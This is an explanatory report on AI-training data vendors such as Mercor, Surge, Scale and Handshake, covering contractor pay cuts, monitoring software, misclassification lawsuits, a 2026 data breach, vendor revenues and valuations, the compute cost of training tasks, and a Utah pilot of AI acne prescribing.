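The existing cases apply only indirectly. In January 2026 a California judge rejected a trade-secret claim against OpenAI because the plaintiff, by putting the secret into ChatGPT, had disclosed it "to others under no obligation to protect" it, as Bloomberg Government's *AI Will Force Trade Secret Calculus Shift, Escalate Tactics* reported. A bank should therefore make sure that its contract with an AI supplier requires confidentiality. The ruling applies less clearly to a contractor who uploads a former employer's file, because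 the employer never chose to disclose it.

Winning a trade secret case might not restore the secret. Bloomberg Government's *Trade Secrets Risk Exiting a One-Way Door* argues that secrecy is lost as soon as information enters a system designed to retain and reuse it. It also cites a US Federal Trade Commission order that made the company Everalbum delete AI models trained on improperly obtained biometric data. The order was not about trade secrets, but it shows that a developer can lose a model as well as the data used to train it.

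Apple and OpenAI are in a legal dispute over a more familiar problem, whether employees who change jobs take company secrets with them. Apple said that at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its proprietary information when they left for OpenAI, according to Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*. Hines (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires back at Apple with trade secrets countersuit* that OpenAI has countersued.

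An agent trained on a dozen officers' corrections might find a warning sign that none of them had noticed. No court has yet decided who owns a trade secret that an AI agent discovers, according to Mondaq's *Who Owns an AI-Generated Trade Secret?*. It is also unclear whether a company may keep consulting a recognisable simulation of someone who has left. This question applies directly to ADAPT, because one of its six scores measures whether the output reads like the work of the expert's apprentice.

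Even clear ownership would not give the bank knowledge that the officer has never written down. The consultancy Ankura's *AI and Trade Secret Protection* (2026) advises companies to ask whether employees who hold such knowledge have a reason to stay. Those employees also need a reason to share it. An officer who expects the agent to take over the job can approve passable drafts without comment, and the bank will then own a record that contains very little of what the officer knows. The correction rate will also fall, and under ADAPT's rules a lower rate counts towards giving the agent more independence.

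## Pay, monitoring and legal status on Mercor's project for Meta

Meta's employees won concessions over the recording software, and Meta needed them to keep working. Contractors who train AI models through a data vendor have less bargaining power. In November 2025, for example, Mercor ended a project for Meta that about 5,000 contractors were working on.

### From Musen to Nova

The project, codenamed Musen, paid $21 an hour. Contractors told Forbes that they were training AI to identify people and products in short videos from Meta's apps. Some also ranked the output of different models. The work was more like the picture labelling of the 2010s than writing a rubric for a credit memo, but some of the workers had trained for other professions. Lindsay, a graphic designer in her fifties, told Dzieza that 85% of her work had disappeared within a year, which she blamed on generative AI. Like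 most of the workers Dzieza interviewed, she used a pseudonym.

Several contractors said they had recently heard that Musen would run until the end of the year, according to Business Insider's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers*. One remembered managers stressing how happy the client was. Mercor ended the project on 11 November, according to Ngo (2025) in *World’s youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts*. In its email, Mercor cited "project scope changes". Thousands of people lost access to the project's Slack, where they got instructions and talked to one another. Mercor soon offered them places on a new project, Nova, at $16 an hour. Contractors who joined told Business Insider and Dzieza that it was the same job.

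Mercor's email presented the lower rate as a trade for steadier work and higher limits on weekly hours on Nova, which would give contractors "greater earning stability". But someone who had earned $420 for 20 hours a week on Musen would need to work more than 26 hours on Nova to earn the same. Mercor could also have offered the extra hours at the old rate of $21 an hour. If all 5,000 people had moved to Nova and worked 20 hours a week, the cut would have saved $500,000 a week. Meta declined to comment, so it is unclear whether Mercor kept the difference or Meta had negotiated a lower price.

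A Mercor spokesperson told Business Insider that the publication's information was "inaccurate" but wouldn't say which part. The spokesperson added that Mercor tells people throughout that the work is temporary. Heidi Hagberg, speaking for Mercor, later gave Dzieza a similar answer and attributed many of the complaints to workers expecting a full-time job. That is a fair reply to anyone who thought Musen was permanent, but it doesn't explain why contractors were told the project would end seven weeks later than it did, or why pay for the same task suddenly fell by $5 an hour.

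When Nova began, Mercor had deleted the help channel and all but two of the other Slack channels, and had switched off direct messages. Lindsay and others could not find a team leader or learn whether they had to repeat assessments. When one person wrote to the support address, the message went to everyone on the project, about a thousand people by then, and people started replying to all. Video labelers need to agree on questions such as what counts as a product, which is difficult when nobody answers them, so the labels from those first days were probably less consistent than the ones Meta had been getting for $21.

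The new rate was also below the minimum wage in California and some other states, but those minimums cover employees, not independent contractors. Dzieza quotes a supervisor who wrote that Mercor would not actively hire in states where the minimum was above $16, but that people there already on the project could continue. Some did because they needed the money. One contractor told Business Insider that workers had wanted to boycott Nova but couldn't afford to.

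### What training work pays

Nova's pay was near the bottom of a very wide range. In October 2026 recruiters were offering lawyers $400 an hour, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*, summarizing Bloomberg's reporting, noted that Surge has offered startup chief executives and venture capitalists as much as $1,000. Gad Allon, in *Is Mercor the Future of the (White Collar) Gig Economy?*, found that Mercor had hired 455 finance experts for one project at $150 and was offering basketball fans $45 to $70 to judge an AI's commentary on games.

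Total pay may still be small at a high hourly rate if the work is short. Allon also lists a Mercor survey for physicians that paid $200 an hour but took 30 to 45 minutes, so a doctor would earn at most $150.

Foody said in September 2025 that Mercor paid an average of $95 an hour, against about $30 at Scale and Surge. Such an average depends heavily on whether it is taken across projects or people. The finance project paid $150 an hour and Musen paid $21, so the average of the two rates is $85.50. But Musen had eleven times as many people, so the average per person across both projects would have been $32.

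Mercor's total payments suggest that many of its contractors were doing very little paid work. In October 2025 the company reported managing more than 30,000 contractors and paying them over $1.5 million a day. That is about $50 each, or 32 minutes of work at $95 an hour. Some people were certainly working full days, so on any given day many others must have earned nothing. Mercor's listing for pay specialists, *Compensation & Equity Expert (Total Rewards)*, explains that projects start at short notice, so the company keeps one listing open for each field and draws on the applicants when a project begins.

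Pay also varies widely between vendors. On 4 December 2026 the job board AITraining.jobs counted 3,988 open roles that stated an hourly rate. For law, medicine and finance roles open to US residents, its *The AI Training Rate Card* puts the typical rate at $300 an hour for Surge and $24 for another vendor, Volga Partners. These may be quite different jobs, since the category is broad. Even so, for the typical kind of work, the best-paying platform advertised more than four times the rate of the worst-paying one, which suggests that a contractor could gain a lot by comparing offers.

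These figures exclude the time contractors spend on interviews, assessments and waiting for work. In a study led by the labour researcher Tim Newman, about 86% of data workers had struggled to pay their bills in the previous year, and nearly a quarter had relied on public assistance such as food stamps, according to Futurism. The study covered data workers in general, so its results may not apply to a lawyer earning $400 an hour. They also don't show that the work caused the hardship, because people short of money are more likely to take it. One woman with an Ivy League doctorate, whom Futurism calls Jen, was living with her sister and on food stamps when she applied for a Mercor job. It was advertised at $55 an hour, far more than she had earned as a cashier or substitute teacher.

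### Working against the clock

Mercor starts collecting information about workers before it hires them. Katya, a former journalist whose marketing work had run out, told Dzieza that an AI called Melvin interviewed her by video and asked specific questions about her résumé. She found the conversation strange but mostly pleasant. Then she had to pass a background check and install monitoring software. An AI can interview any number of applicants at almost no cost, so a vendor has little reason to limit interviews to the number it needs. Katya has applied for dozens of Mercor jobs and has gotten three.

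The monitoring software, Insightful, records what contractors do on their computers and times their work to the second. Mercor can deduct time the software classes as unproductive. If a contractor stops typing for a few minutes, a message appears asking whether they have been working. This makes some sense for tagging videos but much less for expert work, because a lawyer who reads a contract for ten minutes before writing a criterion may be doing the most valuable part of the job.

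Each task also has a target time, and nearly every Mercor worker Dzieza interviewed said that targets got shorter, demands grew and pay fell as projects went on. Managers told people who were too slow that they would be "offboarded", or removed from the project. For the retail expert who used chatbots, the cut in target time from eight hours to three and a half would have lowered her pay per task from $400 to $175, assuming a rate of $50 an hour. If she had still spent eight hours on each task, she would have earned about $22 an hour, roughly what Musen paid.

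Chris, who used to draft episodes of an unscripted television show, responded to the same pressure by working unpaid. He turned Insightful off while he read the instructions, and again if he went over the time target. The retail expert also turned it off before using the chatbots. Mercor's records would look much the same for both, with a hard task finished in the time allowed. This also made the target look reasonable, so their managers had less reason to raise it.

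Vendors say they need the software to count hours accurately and to catch contractors who use AI, which all of them forbid. Because vendors sell human expertise, they try to screen out machine-written work, which their employees told Dzieza is a constant battle. Such work is also a technical problem, because models that train on other models' output gradually get worse, which researchers call model collapse. Mei and colleagues saw something similar when a model kept writing the rubrics for its own training.

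A few chatbot-assisted tasks will not make a model collapse, and other experiments have trained models successfully on machine-written rubrics. The researchers in those experiments knew where the rubrics came from and could check them, but a developer that buys a retail expert's task doesn't know that a chatbot helped write it.

Short time targets also make little financial sense for the developer. At $50 an hour, cutting four and a half hours from a task saves $225, while Mechanize estimated that training on a task uses about $2,400 of computing. The vendor saves the $225 and doesn't pay for the computing, so it has more reason than the developer to hurry the expert. A developer could find out how many faults the hurry causes by having some tasks written with no time limit, then asking a second group of experts to look for faults in both the timed and untimed tasks.

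Tiredness probably lowers quality too, because tired experts make more of the careless grading errors that reduce agreement between graders. AI developers buy data in batches and often change what they want, so contractors may wait for weeks and then get half an hour's warning of new work. Katya took one project at 6:30 on a Sunday evening and worked until she couldn't stay awake. Others on Slack swapped tips for staying up.

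Contractors find it hard to use their experience to get better terms, because vendors forbid them to describe it in detail. Managers refer to the customer only as "the client" and use codenames for projects. One Mercor agreement let workers say little more than that they had been "providing expertise in XYZ domain to improve models for a top AI lab". AI developers have an ordinary reason for secrecy, since a list of their projects would show rivals where their models are weak. The rule also stops someone who has written 200 good rubrics from showing them to the next vendor. Matthew McMullen, an executive who has worked in the industry since the mid-2010s, told Dzieza that this silence is like the AI developers' "pricing power", because workers who can't prove what they have done can't ask to be paid for it.

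Mercor is not unusual in any of this. On Surge's platform, Data Annotation Tech, workers often learn they have lost their jobs when they log in and find no tasks. A Texan who taught voice models to respond with the right amount of feeling found one morning that his page was empty and the support button did not work.

### Employees or contractors

Much of this would be illegal in California if the workers were employees. The state presumes that they are unless the company can prove three things, known as the ABC test. King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*, published by a law firm that represents workers in such cases, gives the conditions:

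- **A:** the worker is free from the company's control and direction, both under the contract and in practice.
- **B:** the work is outside the usual course of the company's business.
- **C:** the worker customarily runs an independent trade or business of the same nature as the work.

A company that fails on any one of them owes the worker the minimum wage, overtime, breaks and repayment of business expenses.

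To argue that it doesn't control its contractors, Mercor could point out that they work from home, choose which projects to accept and can sign up with its rivals, as many do. It could add that a client who pays by the hour is entitled to check the hours. Workers would point to the software, the target times, the compulsory video meetings and the threats of removal. An independent business also normally knows what a job involves before agreeing to it, but according to a suit filed in December 2025, one man learned only after accepting a Mercor project that he had to record himself reading sexually explicit scripts. He allegedly risked losing his access to the platform if he stopped.

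The second condition, that the work fall outside the company's usual business, looks the hardest for Mercor to meet. Mercor now sells simulated workplaces and tests, and its contractors write the tasks, documents and rubrics that make them up, so this work seems to be part of its usual business. The company could still describe itself as a marketplace that introduces experts to AI developers, which is close to how it started.

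The answer to the third question, whether the worker has an independent business doing the same kind of work, varies from person to person. A consultant with several clients has an independent business, but advising companies is not obviously the same kind of work as writing rubrics for a model. In their suits against Mercor and other vendors, workers call it "an entirely new kind of work" that the vendor teaches and that nobody can do outside its platform. Someone who tagged videos on Musen almost certainly had no video-tagging business. California also exempts some licensed professionals, including practising lawyers, from the ABC test and applies an older, more flexible test to them. A lawyer paid $400 an hour may therefore have a weaker claim than Lindsay.

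Scale AI settled before a court could decide how the test applies to it. Steve McKinney, who had worked on its platform, sued in December 2024, alleging that Scale took regular screenshots of workers' computers, docked their pay when tasks ran past its time estimates and moved them to lower-paid projects without notice. Scale disputed the claims but agreed to pay $12.5 million, and a San Francisco court has preliminarily approved the settlement. It covers people who worked for Scale while living in California between December 2020 and February 2026. The sum is less than a thousandth of the roughly $14 billion that Meta invested in Scale in 2025, so it is unlikely to change how vendors hire.

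Public authorities can seek to have workers reclassified as employees, as well as seeking money. In December 2024 the San Francisco City Attorney obtained a judgment that required WorkWhile, a gig-work company outside the AI business, to treat all its California workers except drivers as employees. However, the federal Department of Labor dropped its investigation of Scale in May 2025, on the same day that a former worker sued the company, as Gazetteer SF's *Scale AI gets hit with another labor lawsuit on the same day* reported.

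The other disputes are less advanced. Clarkson Law Firm filed a class action against Surge in May 2025, with claims for unpaid training time, minimum wage and overtime. The firm's *AI Taskers and Trainers* reports no outcome. Mercor faced three class actions over contractor status by March 2026, and another followed in a Texas federal court in May. Koo's *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says* (2026) reports the Texas plaintiff's claim that Mercor misclassified more than 30,000 workers to avoid payroll taxes and benefits.

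In June Mercor asked the Texas judge to send that case to arbitration, as Morse (2026) reported in *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit*. In arbitration, a private decision-maker usually hears one person's claim at a time. If Mercor succeeds, the plaintiff could still recover back pay, but the other 30,000 would probably have to bring their own cases, which few people will do over a job that lasted three weeks.

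The dispute at Handshake is mostly about unpaid wages. Contractors on OpenAI projects told Business Insider that Handshake had suspended their accounts without warning between late December and January and refused to pay for work they had finished. McCormack Law Firm's *Locked Out of Work and Left Unpaid* summarises the company's reasons, which included working from places the contract ruled out and taking longer than its internal benchmarks. At least one contractor said nobody had raised these problems during the work. One person has sued over unpaid wages, and another reportedly received the money after bringing a case. If Handshake did withhold pay because people took too long, Chris was sensible to turn off the clock.

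### The 2026 data breach

The records that vendors collect about their workers can also leak. In March 2026 hackers got into Mercor's systems through a weakness in LiteLLM, a free program that companies use to connect their software to AI models. They reportedly stole several terabytes of data. ComplianceHub.Wiki lists Social Security numbers, passports and recorded interviews with the AI among the data Mercor held. *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data* (Bindley, 2026) reports that contractors and others had filed at least seven class actions by late April. According to one of the lawsuits, the breach affected more than 40,000 people.

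Mercor was reportedly one of thousands of companies that used the compromised software, so it did not create the original flaw, but the plaintiffs say it lacked basic protections that would have limited the damage. Some also object to how much data Mercor collected, including biometric data and computer screenshots, according to OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026). A vendor may need to know that a contractor worked for three hours, but it can check that without collecting screenshots that could later leak. A leaked interview recording is worse than a leaked password because people can't change their face or voice.

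The breach also led Meta to pause its work with Mercor, according to SC Media's *Mercor subjected to several breach-related lawsuits*. A couple of months later, Meta had to suspend the recording of its own employees because data had been exposed.

### Bargaining over data

Contractors want different things. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce of laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, recent graduates with advanced degrees, and people with full-time jobs who train models in the evenings. The last group may like being contractors, since they already have a salary and want work they can drop. Chris, who has no other income, would benefit far more from employee status, provided that Mercor still hired him.

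Some people earn good money from the work or enjoy it. Dzieza met a playwright who was making $10,000 a month. Katya liked her first project, which paid well and felt "like having a real job", but Mercor cancelled it within days. She turned down Nova and applied to a coffee shop, hoping for regular hours. Then she got a notification on her phone that one of her other projects had restarted.

Vendors have some reason to say they can't promise more. A senior employee at one of them told Dzieza that AI developers share little information with vendors, and that a cancelled purchase can leave a thousand trained people with nothing to do. Contractor status lets a vendor keep workers waiting without pay, but it could share the risk with them, for example by paying a small retainer to those it wants on call.

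Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT who studies automation, thinks the problem goes beyond any one vendor's behaviour. He compares the contractors to weavers before the industrial revolution, who were self-employed and controlled their own time. When machines took over weaving, the weavers had to work longer hours in factories for less money, until unions and regulation set limits. He thinks the machines did less harm than the new organisation of work, which gave factory owners all the power.

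Acemoglu expects professions to face a similar race to the bottom if companies can play their members off against each other. Suppose a developer needs 1,000 rubrics on tax law, and any of 100 tax lawyers could write them. A lawyer who holds out for a better price loses the work to one who doesn't, and the finished rubrics then reduce demand for every tax lawyer's expertise, including that of the lawyers who held out. Acemoglu proposes "unionlike organizations that exercise some sort of collective ownership" of the data. If the 100 lawyers sold only through such an organization, it could set a minimum price or ask for a payment each time a developer used the rubrics to train another model.

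The plan would work only if the organisation included most of the people who could do the job. Glenn Danas, a partner at Clarkson, points out that Uber drivers have to be in a city to work there, so they can organise and press that city for rules, whereas a data vendor can recruit somewhere cheaper. Mercor's decision not to seek new Nova workers in states with higher minimum wages was a small example. The plan is more promising for tax lawyers who know US law, because they are harder to replace than people who can tag videos, but machine-written rubrics limit what even they could charge.

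Contractors also face a legal obstacle to bargaining together. US labour law protects employees who form a union but generally not independent contractors, and contractors who agree on prices together risk breaking competition law. Acemoglu acknowledges that a data economy would need new legal infrastructure. Until it exists, winning the lawsuits over contractor status would make it much easier for workers to bargain together, in addition to any back pay they received.

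## What data vendors earn and how long demand may last

Contractors bargaining over pay would want to know how much AI developers pay the vendors and how much of that the vendors keep. There are reasonable estimates of both for Handshake, which started in 2014 as a site where college students look for jobs. According to Contrary Research, which profiles companies for investors, Handshake began selling training data in 2025 and has 18 million students and alumni to recruit from. The Information reported in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* that AI training was bringing Handshake nearly $1 billion a year by April 2026, up from $550 million in January and at most $10 million a year earlier.

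### Revenue, contractor pay and valuation

These figures are annualised, which usually means a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve. Handshake's customers had paid it about $80 million in one good month, not $1 billion in total.

Asplund's *$1.1B/year Indeed for data labelers*, an estimate by the research firm Sacra, puts Handshake's total revenue at $1.1 billion a year in April, with about $950 million from AI data and $150 million from recruiting. Handshake therefore passed $1 billion only if recruiting is counted, and January's $550 million excludes it. Recruiting is also shrinking, since it made up almost all of the company's estimated total of about $245 million a year earlier.

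Handshake pays most of its AI training revenue to contractors. Augment's *Handshake*, a page on a marketplace for private companies' shares, gives about $300 million as what remains after contractor pay, so contractors get roughly $650 million of the $950 million, or 68%. Handshake's own estimate is 60% to 70%, according to Sacra's *Handshake's move to own labeling infrastructure*. Handshake also has to pay its staff and run its software out of the remaining $300 million.

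| Vendor | Customers pay | Left after contractor pay | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handshake | $1.1 billion annualised, April 2026 | about $450 million | $3.5 billion, January 2022 |
| Mercor | over $1 billion annualised, April 2026 | over $300–400 million | $20 billion, November 2026 |
| Surge | $1.4 billion in 2025 | – | up to $30 billion, in talks in 2025 |
| Scale | $870 million in 2024 | – | $29 billion, June 2025 |

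Mercor's annualised revenue had passed $2 billion by June, according to a post by Foody that Riley reported. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* gives revenue of $614 million for the first half of 2026. Both figures can be true if June's revenue was nearly twice the monthly average for January to May. An annualised $2 billion is about $167 million for June, which leaves $447 million for the first five months, or about $89 million a month. If every later month matched June, Mercor would take in about $1.6 billion in 2026.

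The figures for Mercor's cut are harder to reconcile. Contrary Research puts it at about 35%. In October 2025, Mercor's annualised revenue was about $450 million, and it was paying contractors $1.5 million a day. Even counting only working days, that comes to $390 million a year, which would leave Mercor 13% of its revenue. The revenue figure may have been out of date, since sales were growing fast. A contractor couldn't use these numbers to work out what the client pays for an hour of work.

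A company's valuation is the share price that investors agree to, multiplied by the total number of shares, most of which aren't for sale. Mercor's November round valued it at $20 billion but raised only $750 million, and part of that went to employees who sold their own shares. Riley notes that Mercor hasn't disclosed how much.

Investors are also paying less for each dollar of Mercor's sales than they did a year ago. In October 2025 they valued the company at $10 billion, about 22 times its annualised revenue. The new valuation is at most ten times its annualised revenue in June. The lower multiple may mean they expect slower growth, as they would for any company of that size. At the other extreme, The Information's *Why China's Answer to Surge AI Got a $1 Billion Valuation* describes a company valued at about 33 times its $30 million in orders. Handshake's last valuation in the table dates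 from before it sold any training data.

Surge has grown more slowly. Its revenue was $1.2 billion in 2024. *Edwin Chen's Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI* (Moreau, 2026) puts the 2025 figure at $1.4 billion, a rise of 17%. The $30 billion valuation is a hoped-for price from talks about outside funding, and no investor is known to have paid it. Surge's founder, Edwin Chen, owns about 75% of the company and built it without venture capital. A vendor can evidently do well without growing tenfold in a year. Some of Mercor's growth also came from customers that another vendor had lost.

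### How an order ends

In June 2025 Meta bought a 49% non-voting stake in Scale for $14.3 billion and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang, to lead Meta's AI work. OpenAI and Google compete with Meta, and a vendor's orders reveal its customers' weaknesses. Both companies broke off relations with Scale, according to Contrary Research. Hiremath of Mercor said it is rare for "your biggest competitor" to get "torpedoed overnight". By September Mercor's annualised revenue was over $450 million, up from $100 million in March, and SiliconANGLE (2025) attributes part of the rise to customers leaving Scale.

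Scale cut about 14% of its staff a month after the deal and shifted its focus to companies and governments. Dina (2026), in *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO*, sees the choice of a cloud-computing executive as part of that shift. Sina Finance's *Meta投资的Scale AI聘请前Spotify首席财务官* (2026) lists the accounting firm EY, the Mayo Clinic, Meta and the US Department of Defense as customers. Faisal (2026), in *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring*, reports that in early December 2026 Scale laid off dozens more people from the team that serves AI developers. Scale says it is still investing in that business, and Faisal still names OpenAI and Google among the developers the team helps, so some of the work may have come back. Scale survived, but its $29 billion valuation comes from the deal that drove its customers away. It is aiming for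 more than $1 billion in revenue in 2026.

Most orders end less dramatically, when the tasks fail to help or the model has improved enough. Suppose a developer finds that its model relies too heavily on borrowers' sales forecasts. It orders 500 lending tasks from a vendor, which recruits forty bankers to write them. The developer then trains one copy of the model with the tasks and one without, and compares the two on loans that weren't in the training data. If the tasks made no difference, the developer rewrites the specification or stops buying. If they helped, it may order harder ones, but after a round or two the model handles forecasts well and the developer moves on to insurance claims. The bankers lose the work either way, but sooner if their tasks were bad.

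This makes a vendor's income unsteady even when its customers are happy. Customers can also leave easily. Sacra points out that they care about the supply of workers and the task description, not a product that would be awkward to replace. Many experts are signed up with several vendors, so a developer that switches may get some of the same people. Handshake bought the data-checking company Cleanlab in January 2026 partly to have something to sell besides workers' hours.

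These vendors have very few customers, so a lost order is harder to offset than it would be for a vendor with hundreds. About 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from companies that make foundation models, the large general models that other products run on. Its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sacra's *Surge AI* attributes Surge's growth mainly to about a dozen such developers.

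By a rough calculation, contractors lose more than Mercor does when a developer stops buying. If five developers had bought equal shares of that 91%, each would have paid Mercor about $30 million in June. If one of them then paused for a month, and Mercor's cut were 35%, Mercor would lose about $10 million and its contractors about $20 million. At $85 an hour, the average pay that Contrary Research gives for October 2025, the contractors' loss equals about 230,000 hours of work, enough to give more than 5,000 people ten hours a week. Mercor would also stop owing contractor pay, its largest cost, while the contractors would still have to pay their rent. Musen's 5,000 contractors lost their work on the project in a single day.

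Mercor is looking for more customers. It has told investors about newer ones such as Thinking Machines Lab, and it plans to open an office in Asia in 2027, partly to win business from Chinese developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. More customers would protect Mercor, and to some extent its contractors, if one developer left in a quarrel like the one over Scale. They would help much less if developers across the industry needed fewer experts, because the new customers are also AI developers.

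Developers can also do the work themselves. *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026) reports that Meta drafted engineers in a unit of 6,500 people to label data. The unit was in open revolt by June, and Meta's chief technology officer called the reorganisation "atrocious". Engineers are expensive to use for labelling, and they can't replace doctors or bankers. But a developer could hire fifty bankers directly and keep the third that a vendor would take, so demand for vendors might fall even if demand for experts didn't.

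### The argument for expensive tasks

Ege Erdil, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Mechanize, a startup that builds training environments, argue that a developer that expects to spend heavily on computing should not economise on tasks. Cheap tasks, they argue in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (2025), would waste that computing.

Their estimate multiplies four numbers:

C = T × p × G × n

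T is the number of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) that the model produces in one attempt. p is the price per token, G is the number of attempts per training run, and n is the number of runs that use the task. In August 2025, Mechanize was seeing about 100,000 tokens per attempt. Attempts were getting about five times longer each year, so it assumed 500,000 for the following year. It used the $15 per million tokens charged for xAI's Grok 4, and took the figure of 64 attempts from the training of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. One run then costs 500,000 × $15 × 64 ÷ 1,000,000, or $480, and five runs cost $2,400.

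The result depends heavily on the price. Grok 4's price is what customers paid, including any profit xAI made. Erdil and colleagues reply that a developer could have sold the same computing to customers, so training costs it that much. This is right if customers are waiting for the capacity, but a developer with idle machines gives up much less. The number of attempts also varies. Surge used 16 in its CoreCraft experiment.

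| Price per million tokens | Attempts | Computing for one run | Computing for five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | 64 | $480 | $2,400 |
| $15 | 16 | $120 | $600 |
| $3 | 64 | $96 | $480 |
| $3 | 16 | $24 | $120 |

Whether expensive tasks are worth buying also depends on how many fewer of them are faulty. In the earlier example, 40% of the $200 tasks and 5% of the $1,000 tasks were faulty, and the expensive tasks were better value because computing cost $2,400 per task. If computing costs $480 per task, the cheaper tasks are better value, because each sound task costs about $1,100 in total, compared with $1,600 for the expensive ones. The two are equally good value when computing costs about $1,170 per task, or $7.30 per million tokens with 64 attempts and five runs.

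Mechanize's calculation also assumes that the developer uses a faulty task for all five runs. If the developer noticed the fault after the first run and dropped the task, the cheap tasks would cost less even at $15, about $3,050 for each sound task against $3,480. But the developer won't always notice that early.

So the calculation is a better argument for checking tasks than for buying expensive ones. Mechanize sells expensive tasks, and the essay ends by advertising for engineers to build more of them. The essay's basic point still holds for a developer whose computing is costly. If training on a task costs $2,400, choosing a $100 task to save money makes little sense.

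Erdil and colleagues predicted that within about a year developers would pay a few thousand dollars per task. The people Barber and Denain later interviewed mostly reported lower prices. Erdil and colleagues also predicted a shift from large numbers of low-paid contractors to full-time experts who spend months on their tasks, which would mean better jobs for far fewer people. That may still happen, but over the following year Handshake and Mercor grew enormously using contractors.

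### Whether the work will last

Unsurprisingly, vendors predict that demand will grow. Foody writes that as models improve, the demand for specialised knowledge "compounds". Jai Das of Sapphire Ventures, which has invested in Mercor, accepts that AI developers have been the main buyers so far, but expects other companies to follow as open models become good enough to build on. Investors with the same view have also invested in other vendors, including $350 million in Snorkel AI in September (Deutscher, 2026, *Training data provider Snorkel AI raises $350M at $3.5B valuation*).

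Some forecasts are hard to take seriously. Contrary Research forecasts a market of over $400 billion a year by taking 1% of the world's knowledge work, which it values at $40 trillion. Nothing supports the 1% figure, and the forecast is about 21 times what OpenAI was projected to spend on computing for research and development in 2026.

Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* offers better evidence. The US Department of Labor divides work into 923 occupations and 18,797 tasks. Mercor had a language model match each test question in 29 benchmarks to the tasks it resembled, and counted a task as covered if at least five questions matched it. Only 924 tasks, about 5%, are covered, and they belong to 208 occupations. The benchmarks cover 29 of the 36 occupations in computing and mathematics, but only 12 of the 89 among healthcare practitioners. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of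 their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage.

If developers eventually want agents tested on all this work, experts have barely started, though the true coverage is certainly higher than the map shows. Mercor left out benchmarks that leading models have already mastered and limited the number for each group of jobs. It acknowledges that both choices, along with the short list, lower the count. Apart from some of Mercor's own test questions, the map also leaves out private material, which makes up most of the vendors' work. For example, a developer may have bought thousands of nursing tasks that will never appear on a public list.

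Developers also may not buy data for every occupation that the map shows as a gap. The map's data suggest that benchmark makers began with the occupations that earn the most in total. Benchmarks cover lawyers' work heavily but barely cover that of legal secretaries and court clerks, although AI could affect all three about equally. Developers have probably bought training data in the same order. The remaining occupations earn less in total, so an agent for each would bring in less money, and a developer would pay less for the data to train it.

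A developer also doesn't need separate data for every occupation if skills carry over from one to another. Surge's best evidence for its simulated computer shop was that an agent trained there also got better at managing servers. That result supports buying the shop, but it does little to justify buying 923 more simulations. Vendors want their data to teach general skills, but the better it does so, the weaker their case that every profession needs its own data.

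Demand could fall if experts can no longer find questions that models fail, since vendors often pay for those questions and models are getting harder to beat. On APEX-Agents, the best score rose from 24% in January to 84% in November, though the two versions of the test differ. If a banker wrote draft tasks about as hard as those, at three hours each, about three in four would have defeated the best model in January, so each usable task would have taken roughly four hours. By November, only about one in six would have defeated it, and each usable task would have taken 19 hours. At $100 an hour, the cost of a usable task would have risen from $400 to $1,900, close to the top of the usual price range. The retail expert who asked chatbots to help her stump a model may have been an early example of this difficulty, although her shrinking time limit would also explain why she sought help.

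Experts can respond by setting longer and more open-ended tasks, many of which models still fail, as Epoch AI found in November. These tasks are also the hardest to write rubrics for and need the most experienced people. Spending on experts could therefore keep rising while most of today's contractors find no work, as former senior bankers replace former junior ones.

AI may also take over part of the job. Models already write usable rubrics for some purposes, and Contrary Research calls AI-generated training data the "fundamental long-term threat" to Mercor. Developers would presumably switch to AI-generated tasks first in fields where software can check the answers, since bad tasks are easiest to catch there. A vendor could permanently lose orders in such a field without its revenue falling if orders in another field grew, so a total like Mercor's $614 million can't show whether this has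 happened.

Settling the question would require monthly data on the hours that vendors pay for in each profession. If the hours worked by bankers are still growing two years after developers first hired them, Foody is probably right. If hours peak after about a year in each profession, total demand will last only until vendors run out of new professions. Revenue is a poor substitute for this data because it also rises when vendors charge more per hour.

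A developer could test whether experts still add anything by spending the same amount on tasks from experts and tasks from a model, training a separate model on each set, and having other experts judge the results. Repeating the test every six months would show whether the experts' advantage was shrinking. Developers have good reason to run such tests before placing an order, but they have no incentive to share the results with vendors.

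Mercor gets 9% of its revenue from customers other than makers of foundation models, and that share is also worth watching. A bank might be a steadier customer than an AI developer, because it has to test its agent again when it changes its lending policy. But it might also find after the first contract that its own credit officers can write the tests. Of all these figures, hours worked would be the easiest for vendors to publish, since Mercor already times its contractors to the second.

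## Physicians supervising a prescribing AI in Utah

Companies also need experts after training, to check what an AI system does for real customers. In Utah, doctors do this work for two companies whose AI systems prescribe medicine. The state normally requires a licence to practise medicine, but its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive particular rules so that a company can test a product.

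On 5 October 2026, the New York startup Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah of an AI system that prescribes acne treatments. Patients give their medical history and upload photos of their face in different lighting, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. The system then chooses a topical treatment, such as a cream, from a fixed list. It can't prescribe pills, and a clinician takes over if the acne is severe or the treatment isn't working. The service starts at $4.99 a month, as Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*.

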